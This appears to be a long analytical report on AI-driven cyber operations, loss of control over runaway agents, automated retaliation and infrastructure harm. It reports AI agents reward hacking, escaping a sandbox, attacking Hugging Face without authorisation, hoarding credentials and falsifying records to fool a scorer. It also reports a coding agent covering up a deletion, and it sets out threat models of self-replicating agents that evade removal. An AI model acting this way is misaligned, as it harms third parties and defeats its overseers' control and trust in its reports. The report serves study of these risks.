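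The 80 to 90 percent figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and outside researchers doubted it, asking why these hackers should get so much more out of AI than other users do. If the estimate is right, people did 10 to 20 percent of the work, and the same team could in principle handle five to ten times as many targets. That would ease the shortage of skilled people, which GovAI sees as the main constraint on a catastrophic grid attack, without any software acting alone.

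Attackers now use AI at every stage of an intrusion. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, the users had applied AI to all 14 categories in a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, from scouting a target to damaging it. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to study, so the sample is not representative. It also leaves out models that attackers run on their own computers, where no company can monitor their use.

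### From the office network to the machinery

An attacker who can change the program on an industrial controller (PLC) still has to know which change will cause harm, and that is often harder than getting access. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) points out that the intruders who have been reaching American PLCs since March 2026 needed no exploit. Yet physical effects remain rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that the security company Waterfall counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025.

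AI can already supply part of that knowledge. Public manuals, protocol descriptions and engineering textbooks explain how controllers, pumps and turbines work, and a model can turn that information into usable code. American agencies described this kind of help in their August 2026 warning about AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers. Such help saves an attacker weeks of study and works best against standard equipment.

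Knowledge of a particular plant is harder to get. Textbooks do not cover which valve a given controller operates or how much pressure a certain pipe can take. Stuxnet's developers needed years of intelligence gathering to learn such things about Natanz. An agent inside a plant's network could search for drawings, stored programs and operators' notes, and Thomas expects AI to map such systems quietly and without tiring. The one known attempt failed before reaching this stage. Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) reports that the intruder in the Mexican government networks used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the operation, but the passwords tried at the water utility did not work.

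According to Help Net Security, the Russian security company Kaspersky says industrial firms are putting their engineering problems to public AI models, and predicts that the knowledge building up there will eventually help attackers. That depends on whether AI companies train their models on those conversations and whether the models then reproduce details of a particular plant. General know-how seems more likely to leak this way than the settings of one town's waterworks.

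AI helps least with testing. The Toronto worm succeeded because it could fail, read the error and try again, and a computer shows within seconds whether a break-in has worked. Machinery gives slower feedback, and a wrong command may do nothing, trip the safety system or alert the staff, so the attacker may not get a second try. Stuxnet's developers probably practised on real centrifuges for this reason. A good simulation of the plant could replace some of that practice, but somebody would first have to build it from accurate plans.

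Malware that relies on a language model also needs a computer that can run the model. PLCs are far too small, and many plants limit their outside connections. An agent inside such a plant would need either a suitable computer on site or a link to a captured GPU elsewhere, and defenders could cut that link. Stuxnet avoided this problem because its developers made the difficult decisions in advance and stored them as simple rules. An attacker today could do the same by using AI to design the payload and then releasing ordinary code.

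These obstacles are greatest for precise attacks. The attackers who spoiled food in French supermarkets needed only the freezers' own defrost function, and an agent could cause trouble with even less understanding. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so, as Sabin notes, even a failed attack may disrupt essential operations. Software that, like the Toronto worm, keeps trying until something works could shut down a plant by accident.

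## How a cyber operation could slip from its operators' control

Operators lose control of software when it does something they did not intend and they cannot stop it. Most faults never get that far, because somebody notices and switches the program off. Stopping it can fail when the operators have no way to send a stop command, when they do not know that anything is wrong, or when somebody else has a copy. An AI agent might also act to keep itself running, which older malware could do only in ways its programmer had written.

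### Weapons that nobody can recall

The oldest way to lose control of a cyber operation is to release a weapon that cannot be recalled. Stuxnet's developers accepted this risk, and Morris took it unintentionally with his worm. The lack of a recall mechanism does serious harm only if something else also fails. Usually that is the limit meant to confine the weapon to its target, as happened with NotPetya but not Stuxnet.

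Attackers have reasons to leave out an off switch, even though it is the obvious remedy. Anyone who finds the switch can use it, as Hutchins did with WannaCry. An enemy that took over a more elaborate command channel might turn the weapon against its owner. Commands sent to a weapon can also lead investigators back to the sender, so a state that wants to deny involvement may prefer a weapon that runs on its own.

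AI agents make it more important that operators can recall a cyberweapon. Stuxnet could carry out only the attacks its developers had written. An agent ordered to keep an enemy's fuel depots out of action might go on finding new ways to do so after a ceasefire, and its operators could not list those ways in advance.

Victims would probably see the first signs that the operators had lost control. They might find infections in countries that had nothing to do with the operation, or suffer attacks after it should have ended. Operators who had cut contact with the malware to stay hidden might learn of this from the news.

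### Agents that leave their assigned targets

An agent can exceed its orders while its operators can still stop it but see no reason to. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's entire code base without permission, then tried to cover up the mistake before admitting it. A military agent attacking an army's network might make a worse mistake of this kind, such as shutting down hospitals connected to the network.

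Written limits alone do not keep an agent within its task. Its operators also need technical barriers between the agent and everything outside that task, and someone who checks its actions against its limits quickly enough to step in. A breach would appear in the agent's logs as commands sent to machines that were not on the authorised list.

A defender could also misdirect an agent by planting false instructions in the files and messages it reads on the networks it attacks. Several agents working at once can mislead one another even without an enemy's interference. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to each other and set off a market crisis faster than people could respond.

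### Escapes during testing

Developers can only find out what a cyberweapon does by letting it attack something. They normally use a sandbox, a set of computers isolated from the outside world. They may also switch off safeguards that stop the software from hacking, so they can measure its full ability. With those safeguards off, only the sandbox's isolation prevents the software from attacking outside computers.

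Software can escape a sandbox only if the sandbox has a flaw that the software can find and the people running the test miss or misread the signs. These signs include internet traffic from machines that should have no connection, accounts that nobody remembers creating, and unexplained outages. All of them appeared at OpenAI between May and July 2026, before its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

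### Theft, leaks and proxies

A thief can copy a cyberweapon, and whoever uses the copy may be less careful than the original owner. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits stolen from the NSA. Dubber and Lazar warn that states could create the same problem by deliberately giving AI agents to proxy groups. Such groups let a government deny responsibility but may lack its discipline and technical oversight.

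They also argue that someone with only the model's parameters could rebuild a complete agent. This probably understates the work, since Guan and colleagues credited much of their worm's success to the software they had written around the model. But that software may be easier to steal than the parameters. A leading model's parameters often fill terabytes, so a company can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves its data centre. The software is far smaller, and if the agent runs on an open-weight model, a thief would have to steal only the software.

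A large unexplained data transfer would be an early sign that the software had been stolen. Without that sign, the owner may find out only when its code turns up in an attack it did not order. The new operators may still have full control of their copy at that point, but they will lose control if they release something they cannot stop. This is a particular danger for people who did not build the software and may not understand it.

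### The case for a runaway agent that lasts

How much harm any of these failures does depends partly on how long the software keeps running. Dubber and Lazar argue that it could be a very long time. They are concerned with what they call military AI cyber agents, which plan and carry out whole operations without supervision. Their argument has five steps:

1. States have good reasons to build these agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because a threat to those services can coerce an enemy.
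2. Competition pushes states to field the agents as soon as possible, before they have fully tested them.
3. An agent can copy itself onto computers in many countries.
4. The scattered copies can survive the loss of some of their number and replace them.
5. A single mistake could therefore leave a weapon designed to attack infrastructure running indefinitely.

A robot tank that stops obeying orders soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so Dubber and Lazar liken its failure to an industrial accident. But a runaway program needs only electricity and computers, which other people pay for.

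The first step is plausible, and Dubber and Lazar add that smaller states might value an agent that could retaliate automatically. But states hack to spy much more often than to sabotage, and a runaway agent built for spying would do less damage than one built for sabotage. A state that wants to coerce an enemy also has to be able to hold back if the enemy gives in, so an agent it cannot recall is badly suited to coercion.

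Developers have differed in how carefully they test cyberweapons. Stuxnet's developers tested theirs carefully and gave it strict checks, while NotPetya's attackers released a worm that damaged companies in their own country. Competition might push more states to take less care, though seeing a weapon damage its owner's economy also gives other developers a reason to be cautious.

Dubber and Lazar point out that a state could design an agent to copy itself, or an agent could discover on its own that extra copies help with its task. Two research groups have since shown that AI agents can copy themselves between undefended machines, which makes copying the best-supported step. It is much less certain that an agent could survive long-term.

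### Brittleness, size and computing power

Language models make mistakes, especially in situations unlike those in their training, and an enemy would try to create such situations. A runaway agent might therefore get stuck. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield, because messages follow well-specified formats. They cite the crude worms of 2017 as evidence.

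This reply works well for spreading between ordinary computers. It is weaker for sabotage, because an agent can know the format of a message without knowing what a valve does. It is also weaker for survival, because a worm can do its damage in hours, while a runaway agent would have to avoid fatal mistakes for months. A brittle agent could still harm bystanders, because if it misunderstood a chemical plant, it could cause damage that nobody told it to cause.

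Dubber and Lazar answer another objection, that models are too big to spread unnoticed, by arguing that defenders often miss large transfers. At 100 megabits per second, the 119-gigabyte model in Air and colleagues' experiment would take more than two and a half hours to copy, and a one-terabyte model about 22 hours. Dubber and Lazar list four data breaches, including those at the insurer Anthem and the telephone company AT&T, in which defenders did not promptly detect the theft of hundreds of gigabytes. They also expect a well-designed agent to put full copies only on machines that can run them, which would produce less traffic than a worm that puts a full copy on every machine it infects.

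The breaches show that network monitoring is patchy. However, a thief can stop once the data is out, while scattered copies of an agent would have to keep communicating for as long as they worked together, and each exchange would give defenders another chance to notice them.

Computing power is probably a tighter limit. A capable model needs expensive chips, and the owners of those chips have good reason to notice when somebody else is using them. An agent that could not find enough chips in one place might divide the model among several machines, each doing part of the calculation. But a model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token depends on the one before it. If ten distant machines share the work and each handover takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes half a second:

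10 × 0.05 seconds = 0.5 seconds per token

At that speed, a million tokens would take almost six days. Dubber and Lazar accept that delays and limited bandwidth would make a scattered agent slower and easier to detect, but they regard these as engineering problems. In 2025 they expected a workable version to lag a few years behind the capabilities of the time, particularly if a rich state worked on it.

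Defenders could never be certain of having found every fragment of the agent, but they may not need to be. Suppose 100 copies are running, and each makes an average of 0.8 new copies before somebody removes it. After ten generations, about 11 are left. If each makes 1.2 new copies instead, there are about 620. Defenders can therefore shrink the population while missing many copies, as long as they remove them faster than the agent replaces them. A surviving copy could start spreading again later, so defenders would have to keep finding and removing copies.

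### Why early systems might burn out

Some researchers expect highly autonomous cyber agents by around 2030 that could match about ten experienced hackers working for several months. They still think a lasting loss of control is unlikely with the first of these agents. Even an agent that skilled would need to keep finding computers or money, or it would stop running before it did much damage.

An AI agent would also have to keep pursuing the same goal. A worm's code stays as its author wrote it, but an agent's objectives could drift as it runs, and nobody knows whether that would make it more or less dangerous. Its developers, who know its weaknesses better than anyone, would be trying to shut it down or regain control of it. It could keep running only if it had no off switch, disabled the one it had, or belonged to someone who refused to use it.

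An agent that overcame all these obstacles might still be no worse than a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a criminal's control. Botnets can last for years, but police efforts limit their growth. Dubber and Lazar fear a worse outcome. The two views differ mainly about timing, since on both views an agent that could sustain itself would be very hard to remove.

Two developments could make the worse outcome more likely. An agent that learned efficiently from experience might improve faster than its pursuers. One that gained protection from a corrupt official or a hostile government could use computers that other countries' police cannot reach. Scam centres in Myanmar already pay militias for such protection. Both possibilities are speculative, and the second would require an agent that could negotiate with people who had good reason to distrust it. But a small change could turn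 an agent that barely survives into one that is very hard to remove, and developers might get little warning.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best test of these arguments so far began in July 2026 as a routine measurement of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some later joined an attack. About 95 percent of those ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

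The problems had started two months earlier, during training. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The "software store" is an internal service that let agents install approved programs.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents in the software store | No known response |
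| 26 May | Reached the internet from a setting that should have blocked it | One internal team saw some of this activity |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | An alert came the next day, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | Staff found the break-in and rebuilt the store, which also erased the notes |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI had resumed testing the day before |
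| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced a breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained administrator rights over a group of OpenAI's own research servers | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, stop the tests and, on 20 July, connect its agents with the breach |

OpenAI therefore took nine days to link its agents to the attack, and more than two months to understand what the first notes had led to. It had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents, by contrast, took under 13 hours to go from running commands in one place at Hugging Face to controlling several groups of servers. In all, they ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of other private data.

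Outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had told any of them to. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed its notes to another with a larger budget, and the second agent then gave assignments to hundreds of others.

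### Why the agents did it

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for a way to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which reinforced the habit.

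The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But a published description of the test led them to expect a second check on how they had found each answer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

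This is a clear case of agents treating outside systems as part of their task. Their written reasoning shows that some recognised the problem. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites the exchange as an example of how agents could steer each other into behaviour nobody intended. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly took part.

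OpenAI's safeguards might have prevented much of this. In experiments after the incident, the company gave its models the instructions and supporting software that its coding customers normally get, and the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level. This result is encouraging for commercial products, but it is preliminary and comes from the company itself. A military developer would probably have to remove such safeguards, because they are meant to stop the attacks it wants its models to carry out.

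### What the incident says about persistence

This incident seems to strengthen Dubber and Lazar's reply about noisy networks. The agents split their files into more than a million entries on the message board, inside a leading AI company's network. Senior security staff did not understand what was happening even when the activity caused an outage. A town waterworks would be much less likely to notice such activity.

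The agents' project also outlasted individual agents. OpenAI's staff erased the first message board on 6 July, and a new one appeared two days later. On 19 July a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights. Dubber and Lazar's description of self-repairing copies does not quite cover these cases, because the activity could resume even if no single agent survived.

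In other ways the incident was far from a permanent escape. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so they stopped when their runs ended. Early on 12 July a large group of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Wijk and colleagues report that agents' records often contained many millions of tokens, which a model spread across distant machines would have taken weeks or months to produce.

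OpenAI could also stop the agents once it knew about them, so this was not a loss of control in the strict sense. It halted the active tests shortly after looking into the alert of 19 July. But on 29 July, six days after OpenAI's staff had reported all work with that family of models shut down, they found one more version still running. OpenAI had set up that version itself, so copies that an agent had hidden on other people's computers would presumably be harder to find.

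### Test scores and survival

A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The attack affected servers, accounts and data, and published reports mention no damage to physical equipment. The agents were looking for information about a test, and breaking machinery would not have helped them find it.

The agents also did little to keep themselves running. Some volunteered for experiments that crashed their own runs, because the results might help other agents cheat. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, several of the remaining agents just waited or told the others that a password no longer worked. A program pursuing a high score gains nothing by running after the test ends, whereas the runaway agent in Dubber and Lazar's argument would have to keep running for months while people tried to remove it.

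But the two goals can lead to some of the same actions. Passwords, administrator rights and extra computing power are useful for almost any purpose, and some agents began collecting them for the group instead of working on their own tasks. Many also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 records and found faked entries in at least 96. The fakes they found were small trials, and the agents said they meant to fool the automated scorer, not the staff. But investigators need records like these when an agent leaves its assigned targets.

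The evidence has gaps. Wijk and colleagues had too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They say the model made errors and that they could not rule out deception. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". The incident is stronger evidence that software could exceed its orders than that it would act to preserve itself. But a military developer could deliberately build in much of that self-preserving behaviour, because a weapon meant to operate behind enemy lines for months would need instructions to stay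 hidden and keep running.

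## Automated retaliation and autonomous weapons in a military crisis

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people on both sides worked out what had happened and stopped it. Two hostile states might instead leave the response to software. The conflict could then escalate even if neither state lost control of its system, because each system could follow its instructions correctly and still trigger a response from the other.

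Suppose a criminal hijacks servers in country B and uses them to break into a power company. Country A's software detects the intrusion, traces it to those servers, and disables them. Country B's software detects that attack, correctly traces it to A, and strikes back. Officials in B will think A attacked without cause, and officials in A will take the counter-attack as proof that B was hostile all along.

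The weak step in automated retaliation is attribution, or working out who launched an attack. People do this slowly; OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own agents. Software can respond in seconds, but only by relying on clues that an attacker can fake, such as the address the traffic came from. Suppose, for illustration, that two systems each need five seconds per move and officials need ten minutes to understand the situation. The systems will have made 120 moves before anyone steps in. This speed leads to escalation only if the replies do more damage than whatever provoked them, since two systems that only block hostile traffic will soon have nothing left to react to.

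### The flash crash

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compares this danger to the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes. Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that American regulators first blamed a program that completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices collapsed.

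That explanation is disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an official at another regulator held him at least partly responsible for the conditions behind the crash. If so, he had exploited the programs' predictable behaviour, and an enemy could exploit a military system in the same way. Scharre thinks that several causes probably combined and that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

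He calls the military equivalent a "flash war". Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when a price moves too fast, and these tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. But he stresses that war has no referee who can stop both sides. Market losses are also easier to undo. In 2010, prices recovered most of their fall the same day and exchanges cancelled thousands of trades, whereas an explosion at a chemical plant can't be reversed.

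In other respects the comparison makes war look faster than it would be. A trading program can buy or sell at any moment, but a cyberweapon usually needs access prepared in advance, and a system that has used up its prepared targets has to stop or look for new ones. Governments can also choose not to retaliate. No state treated NotPetya as a reason for war, although it did billions of dollars of damage, and decades of hacking between rivals have rarely led to serious escalation. But people made those decisions, and automatic retaliation would remove their chance to do so.

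Competition could still push states in that direction. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that American officers generally want people to stay in control, but that an enemy with faster machines could force them to keep up even if those machines made worse decisions. He expects large-scale fighting to become too fast for people to control only after several decades. Cyber operations could reach that point sooner because they don't require building thousands of drones.

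### MonsterMind

In August 2014, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked NSA documents, revealed the best-known plan for automatic cyber retaliation, a program called MonsterMind. WIRED's *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (2014) reports that MonsterMind's algorithms would search huge numbers of internet traffic records for signs of a foreign attack. The program would then neutralise the attack automatically, and the NSA could also use it to strike back.

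The Slammer worm spread so fast that only automatic defences could have stopped it. Automatic retaliation is much riskier than automatic blocking, because blocking the wrong traffic causes a reversible inconvenience, while striking the wrong country may start a conflict. SecurityWeek reports that Snowden worried mainly about this kind of mistake, since attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries. Someone in China could make an attack look Russian, and the United States would then retaliate against Russia.

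A system that examined a billion connections a day and wrongly flagged one in ten million would raise 100 false alarms every day. Staff could dismiss nearly all of them, but a system that retaliated on its own would need a far lower error rate than one that only alerted staff.

The evidence about MonsterMind is thin, consisting of Snowden's account and leaked documents, some of which WIRED reviewed. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* describes a plan to fire back "without any human involvement", while WIRED's wording is unclear about whether a person would have approved each strike. Nothing public confirms that the NSA finished the program. The evidence does show that a major intelligence agency took automatic retaliation seriously enough to work on it, years before language models could plan an attack.

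### A dead hand for smaller states

Whereas MonsterMind would have responded to attacks as they began, Dubber and Lazar describe an AI agent that would retaliate on its own once its owner could no longer respond, such as after an attack that wiped out the government or cut the country off from the internet. They call it a "cyber dead hand", after Cold War ideas for launching nuclear missiles automatically once an enemy had killed the leadership.

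Dubber and Lazar expect automated retaliation to appeal most to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. An enemy that knows retaliation is automatic gains nothing by killing the leaders first. Taking people out of the decision may also make the threat more believable. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automation can have this effect on nuclear threats.

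But a cyber dead hand would be a poor deterrent in other ways. A threat works only if the enemy knows about it. A state can parade a missile without making it less useful, but if the state reveals which flaws its cyberweapon exploits, the enemy will fix them. Dubber and Lazar say this problem makes it hard to verify arms-control agreements, and it also applies to deterrence. A state could announce that it had such a weapon without giving details, but the enemy might not believe it.

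The weapon would also have to be in place abroad before the war, since it is meant to work after the government that built it has gone offline. The owners of the computers it hides on will patch and replace them, so the weapon would need to keep finding new ways in for years without instructions. It would be very close to the runaway agent Dubber and Lazar fear, except that a government would have built it on purpose.

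The trigger for automated retaliation may be the hardest part to get right. An agent that treats lost contact with its government as proof of an attack could mistake a cut undersea cable or a long blackout for the government's destruction. A longer wait would prevent some false alarms but would not help if the agent had only lost its connection. No state is publicly known to have built such a system.

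### How an intrusion could reach nuclear systems

Automated attacks would be most dangerous if they affected nuclear forces. This could happen by accident because some of the satellites and communication networks that direct ordinary military units also carry warnings of nuclear attack or orders to nuclear forces, an overlap specialists call entanglement.

An agent sent to disrupt an enemy's air defences might follow a connection into one of these shared networks. The enemy's engineers would find an intruder near their nuclear command system, or lose part of their early warning, and could not easily tell why. A state planning a nuclear first strike would want to blind its enemy in this way. In a crisis, leaders might fear losing their missiles unless they launched them at once. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and in that time officials must detect it,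 judge what it means and decide how to respond.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would end in nuclear war. Leaders have a strong incentive to look for another explanation, and American commanders have called the cyber threat to their nuclear command systems "fairly minimal", largely because the equipment is old and poorly connected. But old equipment is not always safe. In the 1990s a flaw in a US firewall could have let outsiders send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic, and modernisation will add connections. The Kremlin said in late 2024 that the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments extended to cyber incidents in 2013, was not in use.

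AI agents could raise the risk by making operations cheaper, which would mean more intrusions into military networks and more chances to hit the wrong system. An agent's route through a network is also harder to predict than that of older malware. A state could order its agent to avoid nuclear systems, but the agent would have to recognise them, and they may look like any other military server. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have said they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. Doing so would not prevent this kind of accident, which corrupts the information that human decision-makers receive.

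The best-known nuclear false alarm ended safely because one officer doubted his equipment. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew the system was new and did not believe the United States would start a war with only five missiles. Ground radars also showed nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite warning. Scharre says that an automated system would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, objected that a modern language model might reason about the context much as Petrov did.

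### Simulated crises

Payne, of King's College London, tested how language models reason in this kind of situation. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the model whose action was replaced was told it was an accident.

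No model surrendered or backed down, even under heavy pressure, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating to nuclear use. The conflict sped up when both sides' threats were highly credible, which is a bad sign for the dead hand because its main attraction is its credibility.

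Deadlines changed the results. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a time limit and 75 percent of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from winning every game to winning a third. One model that was passive in open-ended games became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it was about to lose at a deadline. A developer who tested that model only without time pressure would have greatly overestimated its caution. Automated exchanges between states would put it under that pressure.

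These results come from few games. GPT-5.2's percentages imply that it played only four games without a deadline and eight with one, and the two sets of scenarios may have differed in other ways. The game also declared a winner, which may have encouraged aggression, and no human leaders played it for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. These findings don't predict what a government's own system would do, but they give little reason to hope that a language model would show Petrov's restraint.

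### The Patriot shootdowns

Twenty years after Petrov distrusted his equipment, American soldiers trusted their Patriot air-defence system too much, and it killed allied airmen. The Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, or in an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly also failed. Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator accepted the computer's identification and approved the shot, which killed the jet's crew.

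Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone would double-check before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false report of an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and instead hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

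The two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that war. They were a tiny fraction of the chances for a mistake, because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries. A rare fault becomes likely when enough aircraft pass a system, and the same would be true of software that checks enough internet traffic.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, blames the accidents on the army's faith in automation. After the 1991 Gulf War, the army came to rely on the Patriot's automatic mode while cutting its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned about such problems in a 1992 paper. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents, including these, to flaws in how the armed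 forces buy and develop software.

Scharre draws a more hopeful lesson, that people kept two mistakes from becoming many. The two views are compatible. The crews failed to catch wrong shots in the seconds available, but after the second shootdown the air force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, and the units did not launch again in that war. Commanders misjudged their first remedy even with nine days between the shootdowns, and in an exchange between automated cyber systems they might have only minutes.

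### How much harm physical weapons could do

Dubber and Lazar worry more about runaway software than about physical weapons because a person can stop a physical weapon by waiting until it needs fuel, ammunition or repairs.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is among those who see a much greater danger in physical weapons. They argue that small armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction because they are cheap and a few people could launch a very large number of them. Flying 10,000 remote-controlled drones at once takes thousands of pilots, but drones that can find their own targets need almost none.

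Dubber and Lazar are mostly discussing one machine that stops obeying, while Russell is worried about somebody deliberately releasing a swarm. Supplies limit both, but they limit the swarm less. In a hypothetical swarm of 100,000 drones, if one in five killed one person, 20,000 people would die without any drone refuelling. A real swarm would face jamming, bad weather and air defences, but the example shows why we can't infer much about an attack by many drones from the limits on each one. However, an attacker would have to buy, store and launch every drone, while a worm copies itself onto other people's computers.

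Scharre adds a case between the two, in which a whole fleet fails at once. Soldiers make different mistakes, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment. Thousands of identical weapons running the same software could, and they would stop only when they ran out of ammunition. An enemy might also cause such a failure by hacking the fleet and turning it on its owners. That cyberattack could kill people directly, without first breaking a power plant or a waterworks.

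Weapons in use today are far from this. In his December 2025 interview, Scharre said that tens of thousands of drones were flying over the front lines in Ukraine, but that people controlled most of them remotely and the drones did not work together as a swarm. Some can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a pilot has chosen, even when jamming cuts the radio link. The best-known claim of full autonomy comes from a UN panel, which reported in 2021 that drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that they had killed anyone that way.

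Warships have had automatic defences against missiles since the 1980s. People decide when to switch these on, and the system then shoots down whatever it classes as a threat. In Ukraine, people still choose most of the targets that drones attack. Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to let the drones choose instead, since a drone that needs no radio link is much harder to stop.

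## How large the harm could be

Most estimates of the physical harm that a cyberweapon could do are about blackouts, because one failure on an electricity grid can set off others across a whole region. Much of the damage could therefore happen without further work by the attacker, whereas someone who wants to harm many people with drones has to buy every drone.

### How a blackout spreads

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations must always produce almost exactly as much as customers use. If they produce too little, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 60 cycles per second in North America or 50 in Europe. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

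Power lines fail in a similar way. When one line switches off, its electricity shifts at once to the others. Any line already near its limit may then overload and switch off too, leaving even more for the rest to carry. This is called a cascading failure, and it can collapse the whole grid even though every piece of equipment protects itself correctly.

Operators can stop a cascade by cutting off power to some customers. The Texas grid operator did this to millions of homes in February 2021, after cold weather disabled many power stations. Its chief executive later said the grid had been less than five minutes from total collapse.

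Restarting a grid after a total blackout is slow because most power stations normally draw electricity from the grid to run the pumps, fans and control computers they need to start. A few stations, such as some hydroelectric dams, can start without outside power. Operators use one of these to energise a line to a larger station, start that station, and then reconnect customers in small groups, since too much demand at once would stop the generators again. They often restore several sections of the grid separately and can join two of them only when their currents rise and fall in step.

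Spain and Portugal had to do this on 28 April 2025, after nearly all of their mainland supply failed at 12:33. An official report attributed the failure to technical causes, not an attack. *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the country's emergency medical services, reports that 55 percent of the supply was back by 22:55. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) reports that about 99 percent was back by 07:00 the next morning.

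Cardenas, a researcher quoted by UC Santa Cruz (2024), expected an attack that collapsed a national grid to leave the country without power for several days. Spain restored power in less than a day after its blackout, which suggests this estimate is too pessimistic for a grid whose equipment still works. But Spanish operators were not dealing with an intruder in their control systems, and operators who suspect one may be afraid to reconnect the grid.

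### The $100 billion blackout

A week-long blackout therefore requires more than a cascade. GovAI examined two ways attackers could cause one. They could physically damage critical equipment, so that power cannot return until somebody repairs it, or they could trigger a cascade and then keep operators from restoring the grid.

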